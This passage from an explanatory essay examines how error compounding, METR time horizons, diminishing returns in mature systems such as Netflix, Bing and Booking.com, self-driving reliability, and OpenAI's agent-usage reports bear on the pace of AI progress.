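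Sinha and colleagues then looked for the cause of the falling accuracy by rewriting the record of the model's earlier answers. With an error-free record, the smaller models were still less accurate on turn 100 than on turn 1, which suggests that length itself was a problem. Models with over 200 billion parameters, such as Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect on turn 100 with the same kind of record. But the more errors the researchers planted in the record, the further accuracy fell, and larger models were no less susceptible. The researchers call this effect self-conditioning. They argue that a model trained to produce the most likely continuation of a text will continue a text full of mistakes with more mistakes.

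Self-conditioning can't shorten the horizon as Sinha and colleagues define it, because they count a task as failed at the first error. It matters in tasks where a model can still succeed after a mistake, because it would make recovery harder.

The effect disappeared when the models reasoned before answering. In "thinking" mode, the Qwen3 models were equally accurate on turn 100 whatever the share of wrong answers in the record, even when all were wrong. This may be because reinforcement learning rewards correct answers over continuing the text, or because the system deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh.

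Reasoning also greatly increased how much a model could do in one turn. Without it, DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 could not reliably add more than six numbers at once. The table shows how many additions the leading reasoning models of 2025 managed with at least 80% success. The last column gives the step accuracy calculated from these lengths with the formula, assuming accuracy stayed constant.

| Model | Steps in one turn | Implied step accuracy |
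|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 99.990% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 432 | 99.948% |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 99.942% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 99.814% |

GPT-5 completed 18 times as many steps as Gemini 2.5 Pro, although its accuracy per step was less than 0.2 percentage points higher. That difference would be hard to detect on a benchmark of single additions.

The ranking is out of date, but the algebra doesn't depend on it. The results for models that answer directly are weak evidence about the leading systems of 2026, which usually reason first. A model that can run code could also add the numbers with a short program and make no errors. It is less clear whether self-conditioning has gone away. Sinha and colleagues demonstrated their cure on a hundred turns of addition, but they also found self-conditioning to be a significant cause of failure for AI agents on more realistic benchmarks, including a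 simulated online shop. An agent that works for hours on a codebase has to consult its earlier work, so it can't approach each turn afresh.

### Ord's half-life model

Real tasks don't come divided into equal steps. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, replaced steps with minutes of human working time. He supposed that an agent runs the same risk of failing in every minute of a task, counted by how long a person would need. Its chance of success on a task of length t is then

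S(t) = 2^(−t/h),

where h is the 50% time horizon. This is the law of radioactive decay, and h is the agent's half-life. Doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. An agent with a 50% chance of completing Monday's work has a 25% chance of completing both Monday's and Tuesday's, which explains how a system could handle a day's work and not two.

Under the model, horizons also shrink as the required success rate rises. The 80% horizon should be 0.32 times the 50% horizon (ln(0.8)/ln(0.5)), and the 99% horizon should be about 1/69 of the 50% horizon, a gap of about six doublings. If horizons double every seven months, agents would reach a given task length at 99% reliability roughly four years after reaching it at 50%. The delay would be about two years if horizons double every four months.

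On METR's original data, Ord's curve fitted about as well as METR's own, with one adjustable parameter instead of two. It also explained why METR found nearly the same doubling time at 50% and 80% success, since halving the failure rate doubles the horizon at every success rate. But the ratio between the two horizons is a sharper test. The table below compares METR's published pairs of horizons, each from a single edition of its task suite. The 80% figure for Opus 4.6 is approximate.

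| Model | 50% horizon | 80% horizon | Ratio (0.32 predicted) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 59 min | 15 min | 0.25 |
| GPT-5 | 2 h 17 min | 25 min | 0.18 |
| GPT-5.1-Codex-Max | 2 h 42 min | 32 min | 0.20 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 4 h 49 min | 27 min | 0.09 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 11 h 59 min | about 70 min | 0.10 |

All five ratios are too low, and the two models with the longest horizons are furthest off. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, Ord gave up the constant failure rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve,

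S(t) = exp(−(t/λ)^k),

where λ sets the length scale and k sets how the risk changes. If k is 1, the risk is constant and the curve reduces to Ord's. If k is below 1, the risk falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of k were below 1 for every model and mostly around 0.6, which implies a ratio of 0.15. The human testers had a k of about 0.37, so with the same 50% horizon they would do better than AI on very long tasks and worse on very short ones.

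### What unequal difficulty does to the curve

A low ratio doesn't necessarily mean that the risk of failure falls during a task. Suppose that an agent has a half-life of 10 minutes on half of all tasks and 1,000 minutes on the rest. The risk is constant within each task, but the combined success rate falls to 80% at about 7 minutes and 50% at about 49 minutes, so the ratio is 0.15. At longer lengths, nearly all the successes come from the easier kind of task, so the curve flattens. Ord mentioned this possibility in a footnote to his first paper.

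Difficulty varies a great deal, even among tasks of similar length. METR reports that on tasks that take a person between 90 minutes and three hours, GPT-5 succeeded every time on about a third, failed every time on another third and had mixed results on the rest. If it had had an even chance on every task, it would have succeeded in all six attempts on only about one task in 64.

Ruiqi Zhao's *Within-task hazards of AI agents* (2026) shows that when the ratio is below a quarter, a curve of METR's type is compatible with a risk of failure that falls, stays constant or rises within each task. The ratio is below a quarter for every pair in the table since GPT-5, so we can't tell from these figures which of the three is true.

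Repeated attempts at the same task give better evidence of whether the risk of failure changes as a task goes on. If the risk is constant, a model should succeed twice in a row at a one-hour task as often as it succeeds once at a two-hour task, because both involve two hours of risk. If the risk falls during a task, the single task that matches two one-hour successes is longer than two hours, and if the risk rises, it is shorter.

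Zhao applied this test to METR's published runs and found no evidence of a falling risk for any model. The test indicated a rising risk for five leading models in the older data release and for most leading models in the newer one, but the newer result disappeared when Zhao used only the tasks that people had completed under timed conditions. The test also assumes that an hour-long task resembles the first hour of a longer one, which METR's data can't confirm. The paper is a preprint whose single author relied on AI assistants for much of the mathematics, so it needs independent checking. Its warning about the ratio, however, follows from older results in survival analysis.

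The low ratio of the 80% horizon to the 50% horizon is probably in part a measurement artefact. METR (2026) explains that models occasionally fail very easy tasks, which flattens its logistic curve. When METR replaced Opus 4.6's results on tasks under 15 minutes with perfect scores, the 50% horizon dropped from 12 hours to 9 and the 80% horizon rose to over two hours, more than doubling the ratio. Errors in the human times also flatten the curve. METR's rough correction for them gives a 50% horizon of 7 hours 38 minutes and an 80% horizon of 1 hour 16 minutes, a ratio of 0.17.

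Ord's numerical prediction doesn't match METR's published curves, but his idea of a constant risk within each task could still be right. The choice of model matters most to people who need high reliability. The half-life model would put Opus 4.6's 99% horizon at about ten minutes, while a Weibull curve with a k of 0.6 would put it at about 40 seconds. METR doesn't publish 99% horizons because measuring them would take many more very short tasks. Ord also considers them deeply uncertain, and notes that two curves that fit the data about equally well give estimates that differ by a factor of 20.

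### Clustered errors, repairs and hard steps

Step accuracy determines how long a task a model can complete only if errors are independent. Suppose a model misreads the instructions for one task in a hundred, gets every step of that task wrong, and makes no other mistakes. Its average step accuracy is 99%, and it completes 99% of tasks of any length. With independent errors, the same accuracy would let it complete only about half of 69-step tasks. For a given average accuracy, clustered errors therefore allow longer tasks than the formula predicts.

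The timing of errors differs between models too. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (2026) measured how long models playing various characters would wait before eating. For GPT-4o-mini, the risk of giving in stayed low and nearly flat. For Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, it was concentrated in the first two or three simulated minutes, and for Llama 3.1 8B, it peaked early and rose again near the end. The study tested restraint in small or older models, so it may have little bearing on long programming tasks, but it does not support a single failure curve for all models.

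The assumption that nobody repairs errors is the least realistic of the three. Suppose an agent makes an error on 1% of steps but fixes nine out of ten of them. Then only 0.1% of steps leave an uncorrected error, and the 50% horizon rises from 69 steps to 693. Without error correction, the agent would need 99.9% step accuracy to reach the same horizon.

Models do seem to be getting better at adapting to their mistakes. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* attributes the growth in the length of tasks they can complete mainly to this and to greater reliability. In failed runs, GPT-4 from late 2023 often repeated an action that hadn't worked, while the newer model did so much less. Single-question benchmarks can't measure this skill, which supports Sinha and colleagues' claim that such benchmarks understate progress, though the mechanism differs from the one in their formula.

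The assumption that all steps are equally hard is a more serious problem for the compounding argument, because hard steps limit models to shorter tasks than the formula predicts. If a task has 100 ordinary steps, each of which a model gets right 99.9% of the time, and one hard step that it gets right half the time, the model completes the task 45% of the time. Cutting the error rate on the ordinary steps to a tenth raises that only to 49.5%. Further gains on those steps can't raise it above 50%, so any larger improvement has to come from the hard step.

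Long tasks may well contain more steps of this kind. METR does not count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, since many people could solve them in parallel. Its typical long task is closer to debugging a complex system, where each fix reveals a problem that makes sense only given what came before.

GPT-5's consistent failures also look more like the result of hard steps than of random slips. If slips were the main cause, repeated attempts at a task near the horizon would usually produce at least one success, but GPT-5 failed all six attempts at a third of the tasks. Six attempts can't distinguish an impossible task from one with a 10% chance of success, however, because the latter would also produce six failures about half the time. To the extent that hard steps are the limit, horizons grow because models learn to do things they previously couldn't. That growth might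 still be smoothly exponential, but it would come from a long series of new skills rather than from compounding gains in per-step accuracy.

### Which models gain from working longer

On some tasks an agent can try many solutions and keep the best, so a bad step only wastes time. In *Long-Horizon Scaling*, Zheng, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied 71 such tasks in research and engineering, including speeding up software and proving theorems. They tested ten models, four or five on each category of task, and recorded each model's best verified score so far as it used more computation.

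Average scores rose in every interval, from 38.3 out of 100 at the end of the first to 44.9 at the end of the last, while the computation used grew by a factor of 2.5 to 3. These averages don't show that more and more runs stalled, with the share of models still improving on a given task falling from 83% to 48% over the same period. A rule for stopping runs that seemed unlikely to improve cut running time by about a third and lost only 2.4% of the score on one benchmark and 3.3% on the other.

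Zheng and colleagues modelled the odds of the score, q/(1 − q), as a power of computation, so each doubling multiplies the odds by a fixed factor that depends on the model and the category of task. The gains in score therefore shrink as the score approaches its ceiling. These diminishing returns within a single run don't contradict Sinha and colleagues, who argue that a more accurate model can complete longer tasks, not that any model benefits from more time on the same task.

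The models that started best did not always gain most. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 began the formal mathematics tasks with similar scores, but their scores later diverged. On software optimisation, three models had made at least 91% of their gains after using 60% of the budget, compared with about 72% for GLM 5.2. In systems and software engineering, scores on scientific reasoning tests better predicted which models would keep improving, while scores on tests of work on whole code repositories better predicted the final score. These correlations are tentative because there were only five models per category. They suggest that a short test can miss differences that appear only over a long run, and that step accuracy does not always explain these differences.

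### Why compounding may need answers that can be checked

Gains continue to compound only if developers keep cutting the error rate, which gets harder when nobody can tell a right step from a wrong one. Zhimin Zhao (2026) argues in *Why Code, Why Now* that the quality of feedback limits progress more than model size does.

| Level | Feedback | Effect of scaling | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | None | No progress | Deciding whether any given program will ever stop |
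| 1 | The target shifts in response to learning | Unstable | Gaming a ranking algorithm |
| 2 | Noisy | Depends on the data | Spam detection |
| 3 | Exposes wrong answers but never confirms right ones | Converges without confirmation | Testing a program |
| 4 | Immediate and certain | Predictable | Compiling a program, checking a formal proof |

Code is unusually easy to learn from because its errors are local. A compiler can identify the line with the mismatch, but no comparable tool can locate where an essay goes wrong. The parts of a program also keep most of their meaning when reused elsewhere, so a pattern learned in one project helps in the next. Zhimin Zhao thinks these properties matter more than the final pass-or-fail result, which shows that a program failed but not where or why.

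The compounding argument makes reliable feedback more important. Raising step accuracy from 99% to 99.9% means correcting errors that occur once in every few hundred steps. If the people or programs that mark the answers are wrong 1% of the time, their marks are of limited use for correcting such rare errors, unless the marking mistakes are random enough to average out. Agents also need feedback to repair their own errors, because they can't fix a mistake they have no way of noticing. In METR's failed runs, agents struggled most in environments without clear feedback or where they had to search for the relevant information.

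Zhimin Zhao's hierarchy is theoretical and has no experiments of its own, and most work falls between its levels. Even programming is only partly at the top level, because a program can compile and pass its tests and still be wrong. The hierarchy still plausibly explains why the doubling of horizons is clearest in software, and why models did worse when METR asked for judgment. METR has found similar exponential trends in other fields, but a benchmark in any field needs answers that someone can mark.

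## How hard marginal gains are in production systems

If errors compound over a long task, even a tiny gain in accuracy can be valuable, but someone still has to find it, show that it is real and keep it working for millions of customers. The best public evidence of how hard this is comes from recommendation, search and advertising, where companies have tuned the same systems for decades. Gains there usually shrink as a system matures, although a new type of model has recently produced large gains again in recommendation.

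### The Netflix Prize

In October 2006 Netflix, which then rented out DVDs by post, offered $1 million to anyone who could predict its customers' film ratings 10% more accurately than its own program, Cinematch. Contestants could download about 100 million ratings, from one to five stars, that 480,189 customers had given to 17,770 titles, and had to predict other ratings that Netflix had held back. Netflix measured accuracy by root mean squared error (RMSE), the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true ratings. Predicting each film's average rating gave an RMSE of 1.054. Cinematch scored 0.9514, and the target was 0.8563.

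One team beat Cinematch within six days. The table shows the best scores on the public leaderboard after that.

| Date | Best RMSE | Improvement on Cinematch | Percentage points gained since the row above |
|---|---|---|---|
| October 2006 | 0.9514 | 0 | – |
| October 2007 | 0.8712 | 8.43% | 8.43 |
| October 2008 | 0.8616 | 9.44% | 1.01 |
| June 2009 | 0.8558 | 10.05% | 0.61 |
| July 2009 | 0.8553 | 10.10% | 0.05 |

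The first year brought more than eight times as much progress as the second. In *Recommend a Movie, Win a Million Bucks*, Sill (2010) describes the later stages from a contestant's perspective. The top of the leaderboard could stay unchanged for weeks or even months. Teams counted progress in steps of 0.0001 RMSE, and under his team's rules for sharing the prize, each step was worth almost $7,000.

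The leading teams advanced by blending, or combining the predictions of many models. A blend gains most from models whose errors differ. Sill's favourite example was a model that used only the day of the week. It was terrible on its own, but customers gave slightly lower ratings on Mondays, and a blend could use that if no other model had captured it. *The BigChaos Solution to the Netflix Grand Prize* (Töscher, Jahrer and Bell, 2009) describes how part of the winning team trained 101 models one after another, stopping each at the point where it most improved the blend with all the earlier ones. In a large blend, that point often came after the model's own accuracy had started to fall.

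By the final month, the winners had concluded that even a new and accurate model was unlikely to make a difference, so they worked on the blending itself. One of their blending methods reached an RMSE of 0.8606 with 75 models and 0.8603 with 454, so a sixfold increase in the number of models lowered the RMSE by only 0.0003, or three of Sill's smallest steps. This comparison understates the value of the other 379 models, because the team had picked the 75 for their usefulness.

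Some of this complexity was temporary. Sill reports that Pragmatic Theory, two contestants from Quebec, later built a single model with an RMSE of 0.8713, practically the same as that of the blend of about 100 models that had won the 2007 progress prize. People had needed the large blend to find out which effects mattered before they could build those effects into one model.

### A target close to the noise

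Part of the slowdown may have come from the test rather than from the difficulty of recommending films. People don't rate consistently, so no model can predict their ratings perfectly. Amatriain's *Big & Personal*, an insider's account of Netflix's recommendations, says this limit was fairly close to the prize threshold and might explain why the last small gains took so much effort. The limit corresponds to the floor in Hoffmann and colleagues' scaling law.

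How much of the apparent slowdown the floor explains depends on its level. If the floor was at 0.85, a hypothetical figure, the removable error fell by 79% in the first year, 45% in the second and 50% in the next nine months, so progress was still fast when the contest ended. If it was at 0.80, the falls were 53%, 13% and 9%, and progress really did slow. We can't tell from the leaderboard alone which figure is closer to the truth, and the same problem affects any benchmark with ambiguous questions or wrong answer keys.

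### What Netflix deployed

Netflix used important parts of what its $1 million contest produced, but it never used the complete winning blend of algorithms.

The team that won the first progress prize reported working more than 2,000 hours on a combination of 107 algorithms. According to Amatriain, Netflix took the two best. Matrix factorization, which describes each customer and each film by a list of numbers and multiplies the lists together to predict a rating, had an RMSE of 0.8914. A restricted Boltzmann machine, a simple type of neural network, had an RMSE of 0.8990. A linear blend of the two reached about 0.88, which improved on Cinematch by about 7.5%, or nearly nine-tenths of the improvement from all 107 algorithms.

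Even these two methods needed more engineering. The contestants had built them for 100 million ratings, but Netflix had more than 5 billion, and the programs could not adapt as customers added new ratings. Netflix solved both problems and was still using the two methods in 2013. It also tested some of the new methods in the final blend, but the extra accuracy did not seem to justify the work of putting them into production.

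Sill gave a more favourable account three years earlier, saying that Netflix had adopted many of the winning techniques and had seen customer loyalty increase. The two accounts are partly compatible, because the final blend also contained versions of the two methods that Netflix had already adopted. But Amatriain was better placed to know what the company ran, and Sill offers no test that separates the effect of better recommendations from that of Netflix's other changes.

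Netflix also launched streaming in 2007, a year into the contest, which changed what it needed from recommendations. In the Netflix blog post quoted in Techdirt's *Why Netflix Never Implemented The Algorithm That Won The Netflix $1 Million*, the company explains that DVD customers chose carefully, days before they would watch a film, and gave no feedback while watching. Streaming customers want something to watch immediately and can sample several titles, and Netflix can see whether they finish one. By the time the contestants reached the target, after almost three years of work, predicting star ratings mattered less to Netflix.

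### Why a better test score may not help users

Even when the business stays the same, a model that does better on stored data may not do better with customers. The travel site Booking.com has unusually good evidence on this because it checks its models with A/B tests, which randomly assign users to one of two versions of a live system and compare the results. *Learning to Match* (Mavridis, Estevez and Bernardi, 2018) reports that by 2018 the company was running hundreds of models, all of which had passed such tests.

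A year later, in *150 successful machine learning models* (2019), the same three researchers examined about 150 successful uses of machine learning on the site. For 23 pairs of models, each consisting of a model that had already proved its value and a newer version, they measured how much the newer model improved the score on stored data and how much it changed a business metric in an A/B test. The correlation between the two changes was −0.1, with a 90% confidence interval from −0.45 to 0.27. They concluded that performance on stored data can show that a model works but not that customers will benefit.

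With 23 pairs, the study can't rule out a weak positive relationship. It also covers only improvements to models that already worked. For those models, further gains in accuracy were a poor guide to gains in business performance. This doesn't mean that accuracy is useless, since a model that predicted at random would presumably have done badly on both measures.

Bernardi and colleagues suggest several explanations. Some models had reached the point where better predictions no longer changed what customers did. Others had improved a stand-in for the goal, such as clicks, without improving the goal itself. For example, showing a customer many similar hotels can increase clicks while making it harder to choose one. Predictions can also become so accurate that customers find them unsettling.

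Another explanation is that the test includes many customers whom the change can't affect. When a new model is only slightly better than the old one, the two agree about most customers, who see the same page either way. If the models disagree about 10% of customers and those customers book 1% more often, bookings across the whole site rise by only about 0.1%, which is much harder to detect.

### How A/B tests set the pace

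Most ideas that reach an A/B test fail, even though the teams that built them usually expected them to help. In experiments across Microsoft, about a third of the ideas significantly improved the metric they targeted, a third made no significant difference and a third made it worse (Dmitriev, 2016). The success rate was lower at Bing, Microsoft's search engine, which its engineers had already optimised heavily. Kohavi, in *Seven rules of thumb for web site experimenters*, puts it at about 10 to 20% and considers that typical of search engines.

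*Introduction and motivation*, the first chapter of Kohavi, Tang and Xu's book on A/B testing, reports that several hundred people worked on the relevance of Bing's search results, aiming to improve one overall metric by 2% a year. The 2% was the sum of the gains from every change they shipped. If a typical successful change added 0.1% (an invented figure), the team would need 20 of them, and at Bing's success rate it would have to try 100 to 200 ideas to find that many.

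An improvement of 2% a year compounds to about 22% over ten years and doubles the metric in 35. A time horizon that doubles every four months grows by more in one month than Bing's metric would in six years at its target rate. The comparison is a little unfair, since nobody knows how to convert a point of search quality into hours of work, but it shows why people who run mature products and people who follow AI benchmarks often have different intuitions about progress.

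Even within Bing, the measured rate of improvement depends heavily on the metric. Over roughly the same period, the company found dozens of changes a month that together raised revenue per search by 10 to 25% a year. Over ten years, those rates would multiply revenue per search by 2.6 to 9.3. Bing could have raised revenue in the short run by covering the page with advertisements, so its overall metric also counted how often users came back. The slower growth in that metric is therefore a better guide to how quickly the search engine improved for its users.

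### Smaller effects need much larger tests

An A/B test has to distinguish the effect of a change from the ordinary variation between users. A common rule for the number of users needed in each group is

n ≈ 16σ² / Δ²,

where σ² is the variance of the metric from one user to another and Δ is the difference the test should detect. The rule gives an 80% chance of detecting a real effect of that size, with a 5% false-positive rate. Since Δ is squared, halving the effect requires four times as many users.

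If a shopping site needs 100,000 users in each group of an experiment to detect a 2% change in revenue, it would need 20² = 400 times as many, or 40 million in each group, to detect a 0.1% change, which is one-twentieth as large. Bing had about 100 million monthly users in the United States when its engineers made this calculation, so one such test, with 80 million people across its two groups, would have used most of them. Microsoft therefore had to put each user into several experiments at once.

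Better statistical methods reduce the number of people a test needs. Engineers can adjust for how each user behaved before the test, or analyse only the users whom the change affected. In the hotel example, looking for a 0.1% effect among all customers would take 100 times as many people as looking for a 1% effect. If the engineers count only the 10% for whom the models disagree, they need about ten times as many. The square law still applies to the remaining variation, so engineers working on a product with few users can't detect the small gains that a mature product depends on.

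When few ideas work, a positive result is also harder to trust. Suppose 150 of 1,000 ideas work. Tests with the usual settings detect about 120 of them but also produce about 43 false positives among the other 850, so about a quarter of the apparent winners don't work. In a more extreme case from Kohavi, only one idea in 500 works, and the chance that a positive result is real drops to 3.1%. For this reason, Bing's relevance team counted a gain toward its 2% only after measuring it again in a separate experiment.

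Kohavi also warns against trusting surprisingly large gains. The effects of most Bing experiments on sessions per user were close to zero, with a standard deviation of about 0.25%. An apparent gain of 2% would be eight standard deviations from the average, so a bug is much more likely to explain it than a breakthrough. This advice is sensible for a team making small changes to an established product, but it would be less useful to a team testing a completely new kind of model, because past experiments are a poor guide to how large the effect could be.

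### Costs that grow with the system

A change that wins its A/B test also creates maintenance work later. *Hidden Technical Debt in Machine Learning Systems* (2015), by Sculley and colleagues at Google, describes this work as a debt, because a team gains something quickly and then has to maintain it for years.

Much of the debt comes from entanglement. A model learns how much weight to give each input based on all the others, so adding, removing or altering one input can change the weights of the rest. Sculley and colleagues call this the CACE principle, for "Changing Anything Changes Everything". Blends have the same problem, because improving one model can make the blend worse if its remaining errors become more like those of the other models. Netflix's contestants could retrain everything until the score improved, but a company has to retrain while customers are using the system, often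 with different teams responsible for different parts.

Engineers can also add an input for a tiny gain in accuracy and then have to maintain it indefinitely. They must keep the data flowing, notice when its meaning changes and check that it is still useful. Even if each input passed a fair test, a hundred of them can together make the next improvement slower and riskier. Sculley and colleagues recommend regularly removing inputs one at a time to find those the model doesn't need.

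*Ad Click Prediction* (2013), by McMahan and colleagues, shows how Google weighed small gains in accuracy against the resources needed to run a model. The system estimated how likely a user was to click on an advertisement, billions of times a day. The team measured errors in ranking clicked advertisements above unclicked ones, and considered a 1% reduction large. It cut memory use by 66% by leaving rare inputs out of the model until they had appeared a few times. Google accepted the resulting 0.008% increase in error, which a Netflix Prize contestant would not have done. The team also tried dropout, a training method that was then improving image recognition, but it brought no benefit in this system.

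Speed is another constraint. Booking.com deliberately slowed its pages for some users and found that about 30% more delay reduced bookings by more than 0.5%. At Bing, making pages a tenth of a second faster was worth $18 million a year, according to Kohavi's talk in VWO's *Performance*. If slowing them down costs about as much, a more accurate model that adds a tenth of a second has to bring in $18 million a year just to break even. These companies therefore have less room to trade speed for accuracy than chatbot developers, whose customers will often wait a minute or more for a better answer.

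### Recommendation models that follow scaling laws

Recommendation provides a strong counterexample to the evidence so far, which suggests that mature systems improve by ever smaller amounts. *Deep learning for recommender systems*, by Steck, Baltrunas and colleagues, reports that Netflix's first deep-learning models, which are neural networks with many layers, did not clearly beat well-tuned older ones. After the team added many different types of input data, the gains were large both on stored data and with customers. Amatriain had warned years earlier that a company can wrongly conclude that a powerful model is useless because it hasn't given the model the data it needs.

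In *Actions Speak Louder than Words* (2024), Zhai and colleagues at Meta observed that most industrial recommendation models fail to improve with more compute. These models typically relied on thousands of hand-designed inputs. Meta's team replaced much of this hand-designed input with a model that treats a user's history as a sequence of actions and predicts the next one, much as a language model predicts the next word.

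The quality of the new model improved as a power law of training compute over three orders of magnitude, up to about the compute used for GPT-3. Its largest version had 1.5 trillion parameters and improved an engagement metric by 12.4% in an A/B test. At 2% a year, Bing's overall metric would take about six years to improve that much. The two metrics measure different things, so the comparison only indicates scale, but few A/B tests of a mature product produce a similar gain.

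The *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes how the Chinese video company Kuaishou replaced the usual chain of separate recommendation stages with one model that used about ten times as much computation. The company also found scaling laws within the range it tested. Time spent in its two main apps rose by 0.54% and 1.24%, gains that look much more like Bing's than Meta's. Time spent in an app depends on many things besides recommendations, so it may be harder to move than the engagement metric that Meta reported. Meta and Kuaishou were each evaluating their own systems, and neither company's figures show whether the extra engagement benefited users.

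These results undermine the idea that production systems had little left to gain. Meta's older models had levelled off because of their design, and engineers who spent years refining them could easily have mistaken the limit of the design for the limit of the problem. The new models still face diminishing returns because they also follow a power law, and the limit on how long users will wait still applies.

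### Self-driving cars and the march of nines

The last fraction of a percent matters much more in driving than in film recommendation, because a driving error can kill someone, while a poor recommendation wastes a few minutes. Andrej Karpathy, who led the AI team for Tesla's driver-assistance system, describes progress in self-driving as a "march of nines". A demonstration that works 90% of the time has one nine. The next stages are 99%, 99.9% and so on, and he says each takes about the same amount of work. He estimates that Tesla got through two or three nines in his five years there.

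People often cite this claim as an argument against fast progress, because most of the work may remain after an impressive demonstration. But it also implies that reliability grows exponentially with effort. Each additional nine cuts the failure rate to a tenth, so a car goes ten times as far between failures. If a team does the same amount of work every year, the distance between failures grows by the same factor every year. Similarly, a model with one more nine of step accuracy can complete tasks ten times as long.

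Constant work per nine would be much easier to sustain than the growth in compute that the scaling laws predict. If driving failures fell in proportion to the removable loss of a language model, with the corrected exponent of 0.178, each nine would take about 400,000 times as much compute as the one before. Nobody has shown that driving failures follow that curve, and the exponent for driving may be quite different. But if Karpathy is even roughly right, the nines can't come from making one fixed kind of model larger. Engineers must be finding new data, sensors and methods along the way, which fits the view that progress depends on human effort.

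In *Scaling Laws of Motion Forecasting and Planning*, Baniodeh, Goel and colleagues (2025) directly tested how compute affects the performance of models at Waymo, Alphabet's self-driving company. They trained transformers on 500,000 hours of driving to predict how vehicles and people would move and to plan the car's own path. The error fell as a power law of training compute, as it does for language models. For the best results, model size had to grow about 1.5 times as fast as the amount of data, whereas the two grow equally in Hoffmann and colleagues' law for language.

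The study also tested the models in simulations where a driving decision affected what happened next, and more training compute improved the results there too. Booking.com, by contrast, had found no link between scores on stored data and results with customers. Driving may be different because the planner can make fairly direct use of a more accurate prediction of where a cyclist will go. The improvement in driving decisions was shown in simulation, not on real roads, and the study did not measure how much farther a car would drive between crashes for a given increase in compute.

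Even if each additional nine of reliability takes the same amount of work to achieve, it takes ten times as much driving as the last one to prove. Suppose a company wants to be 95% confident that its cars cause a certain kind of accident less than once in N miles. The cars must drive about 3N miles without one, because at a rate of one in N miles, the chance of driving 3N miles without an accident is e⁻³, or about 5%. For an accident that happens once in 100 million miles, that means 300 million miles. Halving the improvement to be detected quadruples the sample an A/B test needs, while halving the failure rate only doubles the miles needed here, but both numbers become enormous when improvements are small and failures are rare.

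Waymo has driven far enough to make some of these comparisons. *Comparison of Waymo Rider-Only Crash Rates* (Kusano, Scanlon and colleagues, 2025) covered 56.7 million miles without a human driver, up to January 2025. It found about 85% fewer crashes with suspected serious injuries than human drivers would have had in the same areas, and 92% fewer crashes that injured pedestrians. Waymo employees led the study, which makes independent checks important, but chance is an unlikely explanation for differences this large. There is only about one death per 80 million miles driven on American roads, so the study covered too few miles to show whether Waymo's cars also cause fewer deaths.

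Google began its self-driving project in 2009, and Waymo opened a service without human drivers to the general public in Phoenix in 2020. By April 2025 it was providing more than 250,000 paid trips a week. For most of those years, passenger numbers showed almost no progress, although the cars were becoming more reliable. A company can't sell a car that is safe on only 99% of trips, so several more nines of reliability produced hardly any business until the cars were reliable enough for regulators and passengers to accept. Waymo operates in cities it has chosen and mapped, and it is still unknown how many more nines a car would need to drive safely anywhere.

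## Whether benchmark gains carry over to real work

Hardly anyone disputes that AI systems' test scores have risen quickly, or that the length of the tasks they can finish on METR's suite has grown exponentially. People disagree about whether the systems' usefulness in ordinary work has grown more slowly. Test scores have outpaced usefulness before. By 2018 language models scored higher than people on a reading comprehension benchmark, but Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It* points out that they were still useless for most tasks.

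In the weak version of the claim, the gap between tests and work is a constant factor, so performance at work improves at the same rate as on tests, but later. A 32-fold gap is five doublings, which is a delay of 20 months if time horizons double every four months. Forecasts based on time horizons would then be a year or two early. In the strong version, the factor grows with task length, so performance at work also improves more slowly and these forecasts overestimate the pace. For example, if useful task length grew only as the square root of the length on tests, it would double every eight months instead of every four.

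### OpenAI's record of its own agents

The most detailed public data come from OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a September report on how its research staff use coding agents. An AI classifier judged whether the agents had succeeded at the tasks staff gave them. OpenAI grouped the tasks by the estimated time a person would have needed, and excluded those whose outcome was uncertain. Between January and July, success rates rose in several length groups. But over half of the successful four-to-eight-hour tasks in the last six months had needed a person to steer the agent at least once.

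Unlike METR, OpenAI did not time people on the tasks, so its data is less exact. But the data is much closer to real work, because the tasks were whatever OpenAI's staff wanted done.

On the same day, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an "automated research intern", a system that can carry out well-defined research tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. The definition includes the words "under human direction", so a system could meet it even if it can only handle much shorter tasks alone. In a September essay for the blog Noahpinion, the futurist Ramez Naam estimated how long those tasks might be. According to Naam, agents completed 86% of tasks under 15 minutes without intervention, and their success rate fell to 80% at roughly 15 minutes. The results for July were about the same as the average for the first seven months.

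OpenAI's second *Research acceleration* (2026), subtitled "The jagged frontier", followed in November and added data up to October. The first two rows below show the share of longer tasks that agents completed on their own, as reported in TechRadar's *OpenAI claims AI agents now complete nearly half of two-to-four-hour research tasks*. The other two rows are rough estimates, made by drawing a logistic curve like METR's through each month's two success rates, with the task groups placed at 2.8 and 5.7 hours.

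| | March 2026 | October 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Success on 2–4-hour tasks | 23% | 46% |
| Success on 4–8-hour tasks | 13% | 35% |
| Estimated 50% horizon | 51 minutes | 2 h 13 min |
| Estimated 80% horizon | 13 minutes | 16 minutes |

The 80% estimates rest on a long extrapolation towards shorter tasks, but they land close to Naam's 15 minutes.

Success also varied widely by type of work. The next table combines figures from TechRadar and an article on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

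| Kind of work | Agents' success rate |
|---|---|
| Monitoring training runs | 79% |
| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Communication | 69% |
| Analysis | 58% |
| Building research infrastructure | 43% |
| Creating environments for training and evaluation | 29% |
| Writing code for inference and serving systems | 25% |

This order is surprising if models do best where a program can check the result, because code for serving systems is easier to test than a status report, yet it comes last. Task length may explain some of this, since answering a question is usually quicker than building an environment. The classifier may also apply a lower standard to prose than to code that has to run. Whatever the reason, the overall success rates depend heavily on which tasks staff choose to delegate.

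Google's *Gemini 4 Argon* (2026), a safety report on its newest model, reports "no significant end-to-end acceleration" of AI research and development, though some components of the work are becoming automated while people remain involved. Naam also derives an 80% horizon from Google's data. He gives it only as a ratio, which works out to about nine minutes.

### From an index score to a gap of 33

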